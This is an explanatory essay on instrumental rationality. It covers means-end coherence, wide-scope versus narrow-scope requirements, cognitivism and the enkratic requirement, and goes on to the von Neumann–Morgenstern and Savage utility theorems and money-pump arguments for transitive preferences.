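# What instrumental rationality requires: consistency, utility and fundamental values

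## What is instrumental rationality?

Instrumental rationality is the rationality people show when they take suitable means to their ends. In *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Jonathan Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. This person would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and to spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. Instrumental rationality is part of practical rationality, which concerns what people do and intend, whereas theoretical rationality concerns what they believe.

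Hardly anyone denies that taking the means to one's ends is part of practical rationality. Some philosophers have argued that it is all of practical rationality. This view matters for ethics because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), it implies that people who have no end that moral behaviour would serve make no mistake of reason when they behave immorally. The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, and decision theorists have since given it a mathematical form. Sociologists know a related idea from Max Weber, who contrasted action that weighs ends, means and side effects with action that people take because they believe in its worth, whatever the consequences.

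The main dispute is whether rationality requires only that a person's beliefs, values and actions fit together, whatever they are, or also requires people to hold certain fundamental values or give some up.

Ada intends to become a doctor. She believes that no medical school will admit her unless she takes the entrance exam, and that she must register for it by Friday. She has not changed her mind about medicine or forgotten the date, but she does not intend to register, and the deadline passes. Most people would say that Ada has been irrational, but it is harder to say exactly what she got wrong.

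### Beliefs, intentions and values

Ada's belief about the deadline is an attitude about how things are, so if she hears that the exam board has moved the deadline to Monday, she ought to change the belief. But noticing that she is not yet a doctor gives her no reason to drop her intention to become one. Instead, she has to work towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* compares intentions to an architect's blueprints and beliefs to sketches of a building that already stands. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit", because people adjust their beliefs to match the world but try to adjust the world to match their intentions.

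A desire is also directed at something not yet real, but it commits a person to much less than an intention does. Way imagines someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. That person will fail to take the means to one of the two, which is not irrational, because people can want things that exclude each other. Intending to do both would be irrational, and so would intending to finish the paper and then not sitting down to write. An intention, unlike a desire, settles what the person is going to do. The philosopher Michael Bratman has stressed that people treat their plans as fixed when they decide what else to do, unless something makes them reconsider.

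Traditionally, a person's ends were whatever they desired, and instrumental rationality meant satisfying as much desire as possible. Much recent work starts from intentions instead, though Way notes that the two approaches are compatible. For Ada's case, it is more useful to take an end in the narrower sense, as something a person is set on doing or bringing about and not merely something they would like. Ada would like to play the cello, but nobody would call her irrational for never having looked for a teacher.

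A preference is a ranking of one option or outcome above another. Ada prefers medicine to law, and law to working in her uncle's shop. She can have these preferences without intending to do anything. Decision theorists work mainly with preferences and degrees of confidence, since most choices have uncertain outcomes.

Ada cares about some things only for the sake of something else. She wants to pass the exam to get into medical school, and she wants to go to medical school to become a doctor. Her reasons must end somewhere, perhaps in a desire to relieve suffering for its own sake. Relieving suffering would then be one of her fundamental values, the things she cares about for their own sake. If her fundamental value were instead her father's respect, she might still want to become a doctor, but she would react differently to learning that nurses relieve more suffering than doctors do. It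 isn't always obvious which values are fundamental. Someone who values pleasure for its own sake may have reason to start valuing friendship for its own sake too, since people who treat their friends as a source of pleasure tend to get less pleasure.

### What counts as a means

In everyday speech a means is often a tool or a resource, such as a car or money, but philosophers more often use the word for actions, choices and intentions. Flicking a switch is a means to lighting a room because it causes the light to come on. A means need not be a cause, however. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, playing one measure of a sonata is a means to playing the sonata because it is part of it, and registering for a conference is a means to attending because it is a precondition. Vaccination can be a means to finishing the school year because it prevents an illness that might get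 in the way. Ada's registration is a precondition for becoming a doctor, though it would not cause her to become one in the way that years of training would.

Many means only improve the odds. Revising is a means to passing an exam, even though Ada may revise and still fail. It is less clear how much the odds matter. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe a Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job and ought to write the review, which he can't do unless he accepts. But if he accepts, he will very probably never get round to writing it. Professor Dispatch, in the same position, would almost certainly deliver. It seems that Dispatch has more reason to accept than Procrastinate, although accepting is equally necessary for both. But Benjamin Kiesewetter has argued that if Procrastinate ought to write the review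 and also ought to decline, then he cannot do everything he ought to do, which is an awkward implication for a theory.

Registration is a necessary means to a medical career, so Ada must either register or give up that end. She has far more freedom when several means would work. Way points out that flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, but that a traveller with friends along a slower route may still be rational to take it. Because people have many ends at once, the most efficient means to one of them can be a poor choice overall.

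### Coherence, reasons and success

We can ask at least three questions about Ada: whether her attitudes fit together, whether she has reason to do what she does, and whether she gets what she wants.

Ada's attitudes do not fit together. She intends an end and believes that she must take a certain step to reach it, but does not intend to take the step. Philosophers call this a failure of means-end coherence, though they disagree about how to word the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) discusses a case almost identical to Ada's and points out how little one has to know to judge it. Whether medicine is a sensible choice for her depends on her chances, the cost, and whether she would enjoy the work, but we can see that she is incoherent without knowing any of this. Her father may think she was born to be a doctor and her best friend may think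 the job would make her miserable, yet they can agree that she cannot go on like this. Her father will tell her to register, her friend will tell her to forget about medicine, and either change would make her coherent.

Coherence can be a matter of degree, or at least of scope. Suppose a man wants good health more than anything, but out of habit he forms the intention to smoke, and he knows he has to light up to do so. If he intends to light up, he is locally coherent, because that intention fits his intention to smoke, but globally incoherent, because it clashes with what he wants most.

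A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude. If Ada has a reason to become a doctor, the fact that registering is the only way into medical school is a reason for her to register. But suppose she faints at the sight of blood and chose medicine only to outdo her brother. Then she may have little reason to register, and the sensible way to resolve her incoherence is to find another career. Philosophers disagree about where such reasons come from. According to desire-based theories, they depend on what the agent wants, while according to value-based theories, they depend on what is worth wanting, whether or not the agent wants it.

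Success is different from both being coherent and doing what you have reason to do. Suppose Ada had tried to register on Thursday, but the exam board's website was down until after the deadline on Friday night. She would have been coherent and done what she had reason to do, but she would have missed the exam. Or suppose her mother had sent in the form a month before without telling her. Ada would then sit the exam and might become a doctor, even though she would have been just as incoherent all week.

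Two standard cases show further how these questions differ. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the first, a woman wants a gin and tonic more than anything else at that moment. She intends to mix tonic with the contents of a bottle she believes is gin, but the bottle contains petrol. Her attitudes fit together perfectly, yet she will not get her gin and tonic. If reasons depend on the facts, she has no reason to mix the drink, though she has a perfectly good one if they depend on what she believes. On positions in between, reasons depend on the evidence, including what the label says and whether she could have smelled the petrol.

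In the second case, a madman's strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and he knows he can do so only by pressing a certain button. If he intends to press it, he is coherent, and he will succeed. On a desire-based theory, he even ought to press it. A value-based theory would presumably deny this.

Both people are coherent and about to do something terrible, but for different reasons. One sniff of the bottle would correct Ada's mistake, but more information about the button wouldn't help the madman, because he already has the facts. Anyone who wants to call him irrational, and not just evil or dangerous, has to find fault with his values, which is much more controversial than any criticism of Ada.

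Philosophers often call coherence "structural" rationality and responsiveness to reasons "substantive" rationality. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue in *Which Reasons?* that structural rationality cannot consist in responding to reasons of any sort. Others think that one kind reduces to the other, or that only one should be called rationality.

### Rationality as winning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher who founded the online forum LessWrong, defines instrumental rationality as steering the future towards outcomes that one ranks higher in one's own preferences, or "winning" for short. By this standard, Ada's trouble is that on Saturday she is further from the future she prefers than she was on Thursday.

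Under this definition, rationality is about success, though not quite in the sense of how things happen to turn out. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Rationality is Systematized Winning*, traces the slogan "Rationalists should win" to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A being called Omega presents two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if Omega has predicted that the player will take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Omega has been right 99 times out of 100. Many decision theorists say that the player should take both boxes, since the contents are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more either way. Yudkowsky objects that people who reason like this predictably leave with less. He argues that if supposedly irrational people repeatedly and foreseeably do better, we should reconsider what "rational" means.

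Readers of the post objected that rational people often lose. One imagined a bet on two dice that pays $100 if the total is under five and costs $10 if it is over five. The bet is worth taking because it gains about $9.40 on average. Someone who has glimpsed a six on one of the dice knows the bettor will lose, but a bettor who hasn't seen the six does nothing irrational by accepting. Several readers therefore preferred to speak of expected success. Others worried that people would use the phrase to excuse their failed plans. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered a more careful wording, that how much someone is winning sets an upper limit on how rational they can claim to have been.

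Expected success seems the better reading, but it makes the definition less independent than it looks, because something has to set the expectation. If the agent's own beliefs set it, the woman with the petrol counts as winning, and "winning" comes close to coherence between beliefs, preferences and choices. If the expectation has to follow the evidence, the definition relies on a standard for good belief that it does not supply. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, make a similar point against the advice to use whatever methods have worked before. A good record helps only if the causes of past success still apply. Gut feeling may be decent for judging people's characters and bad for predicting the stock market, and someone has to judge which of these a new problem resembles. That judgement cannot rest on past performance alone, because it would then need a further record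 to support it, and so on. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that people also need principles accepted on other grounds, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

The definition, as it stands, also gives no grounds for criticizing anyone's preferences. The madman who presses the button gets the future he ranks highest, so he succeeds by this definition.

Philosophers have given four main answers to the question of what rationality demands of people's ends, intentions and preferences:

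- Sceptics answer that it demands nothing, so that even Ada makes no mistake of reason, a view that Hume himself may have held.
- Others, among them John Broome, answer that it demands consistency and nothing else, which condemns Ada but leaves room for a madman who is perfectly rational.
- A more demanding view adds limits on what people may value, so that someone could be irrational in wanting a nuclear war however well the rest of their attitudes fit.
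- Kiesewetter and Errol Lord answer that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons, and that people who do this will be consistent as a side effect.

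## What does consistency between ends, beliefs and actions require?

Immanuel Kant wrote that whoever wills the end also wills the means. This is false as a description of people, because Ada wills the end and neglects the means. It works better as a requirement, which people can break. Philosophers have had to revise the obvious wording of this requirement several times, because it is hard to state it so that Ada violates it but people who have done nothing wrong don't.

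### Which means must a person intend?

The requirement to intend the means to one's ends should cover only means that the person believes to be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get them there, but intends to go by sea because it is cheaper. As with the slower route to Paris, this is not incoherent, yet it would violate a requirement to intend everything one believes to be a means to one's end.

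That is still too broad. The belief that matters is that one will achieve the end only if one intends the means. A dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do so without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends it to hurt. But she does have to intend to use her instruments, because otherwise it won't come out. John Brunero's *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* has a similar case about a teacher who believes that fair marking will hurt some students' feelings. The teacher doesn't have to intend to hurt anyone. But if she also thinks she will mark fairly only if she intends to hide the names on the papers, she does have to intend to hide them.

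Means-end incoherence also requires the person to believe that intending the means now is necessary for her end. A new doctoral student intends to earn the degree and knows that, years from now, she will have to intend to submit some final paperwork. She has no such intention today, but she may reasonably trust herself to form it when the dissertation is finished. Similarly, if Ada trusted herself on Monday to decide on Thursday to register, she was not yet incoherent. She is incoherent only once she believes that she can't put the decision off any longer. Joseph Raz has remarked that, with this restriction, opportunities for means-end incoherence may be rather rare.

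With these changes, a person is means-end incoherent if, at the same time, they intend an end, believe that they will achieve it only if they now intend a certain means, and do not intend that means. Some philosophers would call the person incoherent only if they refuse to intend the means, not if they merely fail to.

It is unsettled how the formula applies when people believe something without being certain of it. Someone may believe that they will arrive on time only by stealing a neighbour's car, which they won't do, while thinking there is a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Some would say that this person can still rationally intend to arrive on time. The encyclopedia suggests that being on time may be only a goal or an aim, not an intention. Others think the formula is too narrow, because people can also go wrong with their desires, or with means that would help but aren't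 necessary.

### Narrow and wide scope

There is considerable agreement that someone in this condition has broken some requirement, but less about what the requirement is. Write I(E) for intending the end, I(M) for intending the means, B( ) for believing something, and R( ) for "rationality requires that". The belief that one will achieve the end only if one intends the means is then B(E → I(M)), where the arrow stands for "if ... then". The two main candidates are:

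- Narrow scope: [I(E) and B(E → I(M))] → R(I(M))
- Wide scope: R([I(E) and B(E → I(M))] → I(M))

On the narrow reading, anyone who has the end and the belief is required to intend the means. On the wide reading, rationality requires only that if one has the end and the belief, one intends the means. One can meet this requirement by intending the means, giving up the end or giving up the belief. Mark Schroeder's *Instrumental Mythology* draws the same contrast for reasons, between having a reason to (take the means if one has the end) and having, if one has the end, a reason to take the means.

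A ruler might intend to stay in power and believe that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality then requires him to intend to kill the rival. If people ought to do what rationality requires, he ought to intend a murder simply because he has that intention and that belief. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping". An attitude that the ruler should never have had would justify further attitudes that he shouldn't have either.

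Beliefs raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. It would be odd if these beliefs gave him a good reason to believe that he can fly. John Broome points out that every proposition entails itself, so if beliefs justified whatever they entailed, any belief could justify itself.

Broome, the best-known defender of the wide reading, argues in *Normative requirements* (1999) that requirements of this kind, not reasons, govern correct reasoning. On his view, the ruler is at fault for combining his end and his belief with no intention to kill, and he can fix this by giving up power. The requirement doesn't imply that he should intend to kill anyone. To reach that conclusion, we would need a further rule: if p is true, and rationality requires that if p then q, then rationality requires q. Most philosophers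 reject this rule. For example, the law requires that if you drive, you are sober. A drunk man at the wheel is breaking the law, but he can comply without being sober, by stopping the car.

One can also keep the narrow reading and deny that people always ought to do what rationality requires. The ruler would then be rationally required to intend the murder in roughly the way a chess player may be required to sacrifice a bishop. Whether requirements of coherence have any authority of their own is a separate dispute, in which Niko Kolodny takes bootstrapping as evidence that they do not.

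The wide reading may not get rid of the problem entirely, at least for those who think people ought to be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* gives an argument in which the ruler is psychologically unable to give up either his end or his belief, so he can become coherent only by intending to kill his rival. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder after all. Michael Bratman replies that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself in that part of his life. Brunero objects that the ruler might not know his end is fixed. He might think carefully and decide to kill, which looks like self-government.

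Raz has an argument that doesn't need fixed ends. He holds that people have some reason to do anything that would make them conform to a reason they already have. Killing the rival would make the ruler coherent, so on this view he has some reason to intend it. But the principle gives strange results even where coherence isn't at issue. Someone with a reason to relieve their hunger would have a reason to kill themselves, since that would relieve it too. Raz's defenders accept this and say it only sounds wrong because other considerations far outweigh the reason. If so, they can hardly object to the wide reading for giving the ruler an equally weak reason. The argument from fixed ends seems more troublesome because it needs only the more modest principle about necessary means.

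### Are all repairs equally good?

On the wide reading, Ada can satisfy the requirement equally well by registering, giving up medicine, or no longer believing that she has to register. Critics such as Schroeder and Kolodny object that these options are not equally good. If Ada has the exam board's rules in front of her and talks herself into thinking that registration is optional, she makes her attitudes consistent, but hardly in a rational way. Giving up medicine is more defensible, though some critics think that she would then be avoiding the requirement rather than complying with it.

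Defenders of the wide reading, including Broome, Brunero and Jonathan Way, can agree that Ada would be irrational to drop the belief in this way. They explain this by separate rules about what people may base their attitudes on. Ada would satisfy the means-end requirement but break one of these rules, because she would be basing a belief about the exam on her lack of an intention, which is no evidence about the exam. This seems a good answer for the belief. Dropping the end may not need a similar explanation, since people often discover that an end is foolish, immoral or too expensive, and it may then not be irrational to drop it. Brunero takes this to be a main reason for preferring the wide reading.

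Some of the disagreement may come from mixing the question of which combinations of attitudes are incoherent at a given moment with the question of how a person should move from an incoherent combination to a coherent one. Kolodny thinks that rational requirements apply to processes such as reasoning, so for him how a person becomes coherent is all-important. Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, tries to keep something from both sides, arguing that moving from incoherence to coherence is always rational, though in some cases how one does so also matters.

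### Could it all be consistency of belief?

None of this explains why means-end incoherence is irrational. It seems easier to explain why inconsistent beliefs are irrational, because they can't all be true. So some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman, Kieran Setiya and R. Jay Wallace, have tried to show that Ada's incoherence is fundamentally a problem with her beliefs. This position is called cognitivism about practical rationality.

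The simplest version assumes that people who intend to do something believe that they will do it. Brunero works through the case of a traveller who intends to go to New York this afternoon, believes that he will go only if he intends to buy a plane ticket, and does not intend to buy one. The derivation runs as follows:

1. The traveller believes that he will go to New York. This follows from his intention, given the assumption.
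2. He believes that he will go to New York only if he intends to buy a ticket. This is his belief about the means.
3. Rationality requires people who believe p, and believe that if p then q, to believe q as well. So he must either believe that he intends to buy a ticket, or give up one of the beliefs in lines 1 and 2.

If he gives up the belief in line 1, then by the same assumption he no longer intends to go. If he gives up the belief in line 2, he no longer thinks he needs to intend the means. Either change makes him coherent, as the wide requirement allows. The remaining possibility is that he comes to believe he intends to buy a ticket.

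But believing that one intends something isn't the same as intending it. The traveller could satisfy line 3 by wrongly believing that he intends to buy a ticket, and he would be as incoherent as before. To address this problem, Setiya argues that such a false belief is itself irrational. Bratman and Brunero are not persuaded, because people do make mistakes about their own minds, and a false belief is usually not incoherent.

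They also reject line 1. Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to go on "autopilot" while riding, so he has no settled belief about whether he will stop. Brunero adds a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but doesn't know whether he can. Harman's reply is that these people intend only to try. But if the man believes he won't lift the log unless he bends his knees, and he doesn't intend to bend them, he is surely incoherent. Yet he knows he can try without bending his knees, because he tried that way last time and failed. If he intends only to try, he has neglected no necessary means, and the cognitivist can't explain why he is incoherent.

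David Velleman defends line 1 by asking why he should have to buy a ticket to Chicago, and risk wasting the money, if he isn't prepared to believe that he will go. Brunero answers that Velleman doesn't have to buy one, because he can cancel the trip. Only the narrow reading would require him to buy the ticket.

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, makes a weaker assumption, that people who intend to do something believe it is possible. Someone who intends to pass a test but doesn't intend to study would then believe that passing is possible, that it is possible only if they intend to study, and that they don't intend to study. Wallace holds that these beliefs are inconsistent.

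Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, objects that "possible" has to be used in two senses here. In the ordinary sense, passing is possible even for someone who doesn't intend to study, because they could still do it. In a narrower sense, passing is impossible given what they now intend. But people can intend things that are impossible in this narrower sense, and do so whenever they are knowingly incoherent. Brunero also imagines Alice, who intends to pass and knows that she must study, but it slips her mind and she never notices that she has formed no intention to study. She lacks the third belief, so her beliefs may be consistent. Bratman had already argued that people who overlook a gap in their plans are still incoherent. Brunero is more lenient about such cases in his later paper, where he thinks a cognitivist might do best to say that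 Alice isn't irrational, much as we excuse people who don't know the necessary means.

That later paper contains what Brunero considers the best version of cognitivism. This version assumes only that nobody intends to do something while believing that they certainly won't do it. Ada believes that she doesn't intend to register and that, if she doesn't, she certainly won't become a doctor. She should then either revise one of these beliefs or conclude that she certainly won't become a doctor, in which case she no longer intends to become one.

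Brunero still rejects it, because norms of belief also help determine which belief to revise. Ada has excellent evidence about the rules, and she can tell that she doesn't intend to register just by asking herself. Judged by her beliefs alone, she should conclude that she won't become a doctor, and so abandon medicine. But she could perfectly well decide to register instead. This objection is harder to avoid than the earlier ones because it applies even if every incoherent person has a problem with their beliefs. Fixing those beliefs in the normal way would still lead to the wrong conclusion about what to do.

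Even if the reduction had succeeded, it would have left open what is wrong with inconsistent beliefs, a question that Raz raised and Wallace takes up in *Comment on Raz*. People who discover that their beliefs are inconsistent know that at least one is false, but they may not know which. For example, an author may believe every claim in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake somewhere, and it isn't obvious that she should change anything.

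In the work that Brunero discusses, Broome treats intention and belief as parallel. Suppose Chris intends to buy a boat and believes that borrowing money is a necessary means. He can reason to an intention to borrow. Someone who believes that Chris will buy a boat, and that he must borrow to do so, can reason in the same way to the belief that he will borrow. Both pieces of reasoning are correct because the same valid inference connects their contents. Believing is taking something to be true, whereas intending is setting oneself to make it true. Alice still counts as irrational on this account, because she lacks the intention whether she notices or not. Brunero worries that Chris might, out of weakness of will, intend to borrow while seeing no reason to, and never ask himself what that implies about the boat. His intentions would fit together, but he would have reasoned badly about means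 and ends.

### Conflicting plans and ignored judgements

Unlike Ada, some people are incoherent because they intend two things that they believe to be incompatible. This is irrational too, as with the paper and the film, or with intending to travel to both New York and San Francisco this afternoon. It is also irrational to intend three or more things that one believes cannot all be done. In another of Brunero's examples, Farmer Joe grows five kinds of fruit and brings four of them, picked at random, to market each day. A customer can sensibly intend to buy any one of the fruits, since Joe will probably have it, but a customer who knows that Joe brings only four is irrational to intend to buy all five.

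Someone who intends to fly to Chicago but often forgets trips can consistently book a table at home for the same evening as a backup, provided they intend to eat there only if they haven't left. Wallace's version of cognitivism also has difficulty explaining why intentions must be consistent, because it is inconsistent to intend both to go and not to go, but consistent to believe that each is possible.

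People can also fail to intend what they themselves believe they ought to do. A smoker who believes that he ought to quit, and has no intention of quitting, is incoherent in this way. Broome calls the rule against it the enkratic requirement, and it too has a narrow and a wide reading:

- Narrow scope: B(I ought to do X) → R(I(X))
- Wide scope: R(B(I ought to do X) → I(X))

The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow reading, rationality requires her to intend to do it. On the wide reading, she can give up the belief instead, which seems far better. But the symmetry objection is stronger in the smoker's case. If he stops believing that he ought to quit merely because he doesn't intend to, he is rationalising. Defenders of the wide reading can again appeal to a separate rule about what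 he may base his beliefs on.

A person can satisfy one of these requirements while violating another. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up this intention. She believes that she will succeed only if she intends to poison the office coffee, and she now forms that intention. Her means and ends are now coherent, but she still violates the enkratic requirement. She could satisfy that as well by persuading herself that the boss deserves to die. Her intentions and beliefs would then be consistent, though we might call her new belief monstrous or say that she has no good reason for it.

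The requirements also don't settle which end to keep in more ordinary cases. The traveller with two destinations must drop at least one of them, but he is equally coherent whichever one he drops. The enkratic requirement favours whichever city he believes he ought to go to, whether that is New York or San Francisco. Ada can satisfy all three requirements by registering for the exam or by giving up medicine, so long as she doesn't think that she ought to do the other.

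## Does having consistent preferences mean maximising a utility function?

Ada can't be sure how any decision about medicine will turn out, since she may register, revise hard and still fail. To deal with such uncertainty, decision theorists study how people rank gambles as well as outcomes. They have proved that anyone whose rankings meet four consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise the average of a quantity called utility. But philosophers have disputed each condition, and the proof applies just as well to people who have never thought about utility. The proof alone therefore doesn't support the conclusion some people draw from it, that every rational agent has a utility function and tries to maximise it.

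### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ada ranks medicine above law, and law above working in her uncle's shop. Suppose she also ranks lotteries, which lead to these outcomes with known probabilities. We can write X ≿ Y if she ranks X at least as high as Y, X ~ Y if she is indifferent between them, and pX + (1 − p)Y for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed axioms for such rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four, which come to the following:

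- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. Ada can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, there is some p for which pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y. Some mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any p above 0, X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z. Mixing both options with the same chance of something else doesn't change which of them Ada prefers.

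Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness. Continuity can look doubtful too, because it implies that people should risk death for $10 if the risk is small enough. Many would refuse, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which also carries a small risk of death.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign a number u to each outcome such that, for any lotteries L and M,

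L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Here EU(L) is the expected utility of L. If L yields outcomes O₁ to Oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

Suppose Ada is indifferent between law and a lottery with a 70% chance of medicine and a 30% chance of the shop. We can set the utility of medicine at 1 and the shop at 0. Law's utility must then be 0.7, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. A coin toss between medicine and law has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

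The axioms determine how Ada must value the coin toss. By independence, she can replace law in the toss with the lottery she finds equally good. She then has an 85% chance of medicine, 50% from the toss and 35% from the lottery, and a 15% chance of the shop. So if she preferred an 80% chance of medicine and a 20% chance of the shop to the coin toss, she would be violating one of the axioms or failing to work out the combined chances.

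The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we replace u by 20 + 10u, medicine gets 30, law 27, the shop 20 and the coin toss 28.5, and Ada's choices stay the same. The theorem fixes the utilities only up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. The claim that medicine has one and a half times the utility of the shop is therefore meaningless, since it is true on the new scale and false on the old one. But on both scales, the gap between law and the shop is seven-thirds of the gap between medicine and law.

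Completeness and transitivity alone would let us number a finite set of options, but the numbers would show only how the options rank. Averaging such numbers makes no sense. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has a higher average than an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. But we could change the 5 to a 10 without changing the ranking, and then the second gamble would have the higher average. We need continuity and independence to make the averages meaningful.

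### Savage's version

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities for granted, but nobody can tell Ada her exact chance of passing the exam. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities from preferences as well. If Ada would rather win a prize if she passes than win the same prize if a coin lands heads, she evidently thinks passing is more likely than heads. Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy six axioms, that person maximises expected utility relative to exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed up to rescaling.

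Independence reappears as the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome whenever it rains, a preference between them should depend only on what happens when it doesn't rain. According to *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023), Savage himself used the name for an informal idea about dominance that he offered to motivate the formal postulate.

Savage's theorem requires more than consistency. It applies only to people who rank every "act", meaning every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. These include an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains and, as Thoma remarks in *Decision Theory*, one that causes great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. The theorem also requires events of arbitrarily low probability. Someone with no opinion about acts that nobody could perform would violate Savage's axioms, but it would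 be strange to call that person irrational. Richard Jeffrey later developed a theory that does without such acts, but his axioms don't determine a unique probability function.

### What is utility?

Thoma distinguishes two ways of understanding utility. Constructivists treat it as a summary of preferences. On this view, we assign one lottery more utility than another because Ada prefers it, so its utility doesn't explain her preference. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, she maximises expected utility just by acting on them, and if they violate the axioms, she has no utility function to maximise. So when constructivists advise people to maximise expected utility, they mean that people should have preferences that satisfy the axioms.

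A constructivist can therefore say that Ada maximises utility without saying that utility is her aim. She aims to relieve suffering, or to win her father's respect, and her utility function represents how she trades these things off. A utility function could represent a miser's or a murderer's trade-offs equally well.

Realists, by contrast, think that utility measures something in people's minds. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took it to be pleasure. Modern realists usually take it to be the strength of a desire, partly because equating it with pleasure would make it irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to help someone else. A realist can say that Ada strongly desires medicine, estimates her chances and still picks the wrong option. The advice to maximise expected utility then has content apart from the axioms, and looks more like advice about taking the means to an end.

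But the theorems show only that we can describe a consistent person as maximising the average of some quantity, not that this quantity measures strength of desire. Two people might rank all outcomes and lotteries the same way, even though one thinks the outcomes range from torture to a dream come true and the other thinks they range from bad to quite bad. We could use the same utility function for both. And even if we could measure how strongly Ada desires each outcome, a realist would still have to explain why Ada should maximise the average strength of desire.

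### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity tries to show that people who violate it will pay for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a newly hired professor in 1955, whose dean has three contracts on the desk:

- Contract A is for a full professorship at $5,000.
- Contract B is for an associate professorship at $5,500.
- Contract C is for an assistant professorship at $6,000.

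The professor prefers contract A to B and B to C, because each time he gets a better title for only slightly less money. But he prefers C to A because it pays so much more. He starts with A and pays the dean a $20 bribe to exchange it for C. He then pays another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. He now has the contract he started with and has lost $60, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

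This isn't quite enough to show that his preferences are irrational, because a professor who knew what was coming could protect himself. He would foresee that if he held B, he would pay to get A back. Moving from C to B would therefore leave him with A and $60 less, and he prefers to stay with C. So he would pay only one bribe, to swap his first contract for one he likes better, and then stop.

Gustafsson therefore describes a scheme that works even if the victim knows all of it in advance. In terms of the contracts, the dean first offers to let the professor keep A for $20, which would end the matter. If the professor declines, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A. If he declines again, the dean will offer him C in exchange for A, and if he declines that too, he keeps A for free. The professor reasons backwards:

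1. At the last offer he would take C, which he prefers to A.
2. At the offer before it, he would therefore really be choosing between B and C, and he would take B.
3. At the first offer he is therefore really choosing between B and A with $20 less. He prefers A, even at that price, so he pays.

He could have kept A for free by refusing three times. The argument assumes that he prefers A to B enough to pay at least a tiny amount for it, that his preferences don't change along the way, and that he considers only what he can still get, not his earlier plans. It also assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. Few people will ever meet such a dean, so Gustafsson also assumes that if a set of preferences would force someone to be irrational in one possible situation, the preferences are irrational everywhere. Otherwise, whether people were rational would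 depend on which situations they happened to face.

The professor might answer that he never had the option of refusing three times, because he knew he would give in later. Gustafsson agrees that the professor is right to pay, given his preferences, but replies that only those preferences stop him from refusing. More boldly, the professor might answer that he could resolve at the start to refuse everything and then stick to his plan. This rejects the assumption, which Gustafsson defends, that earlier plans carry no weight.

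Other philosophers argue that some cycles are perfectly reasonable. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, describes Fred, who can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or a saltimbocca for $6. A difference of $2 hardly matters to Fred, but a difference of $4 does. Baumann gives numbers for how much Fred would gain or lose by each switch:

| Switch | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
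| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every switch is an improvement, so Fred has no best option. Baumann concludes that preferences must be transitive when a person cares about only one thing, such as taste, but not always when a person weighs several things and one of them, like Fred's money, doesn't count in proportion to its amount. He adds that Fred can't do any better and so can't be at fault.

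The table explains how someone could come to have cyclic preferences, but it doesn't protect Fred from the dean. Fred should be especially easy to exploit, because small payments barely matter to him. Defending him requires rejecting one of the money pump's assumptions, not just showing that each of his preferences makes sense on its own.

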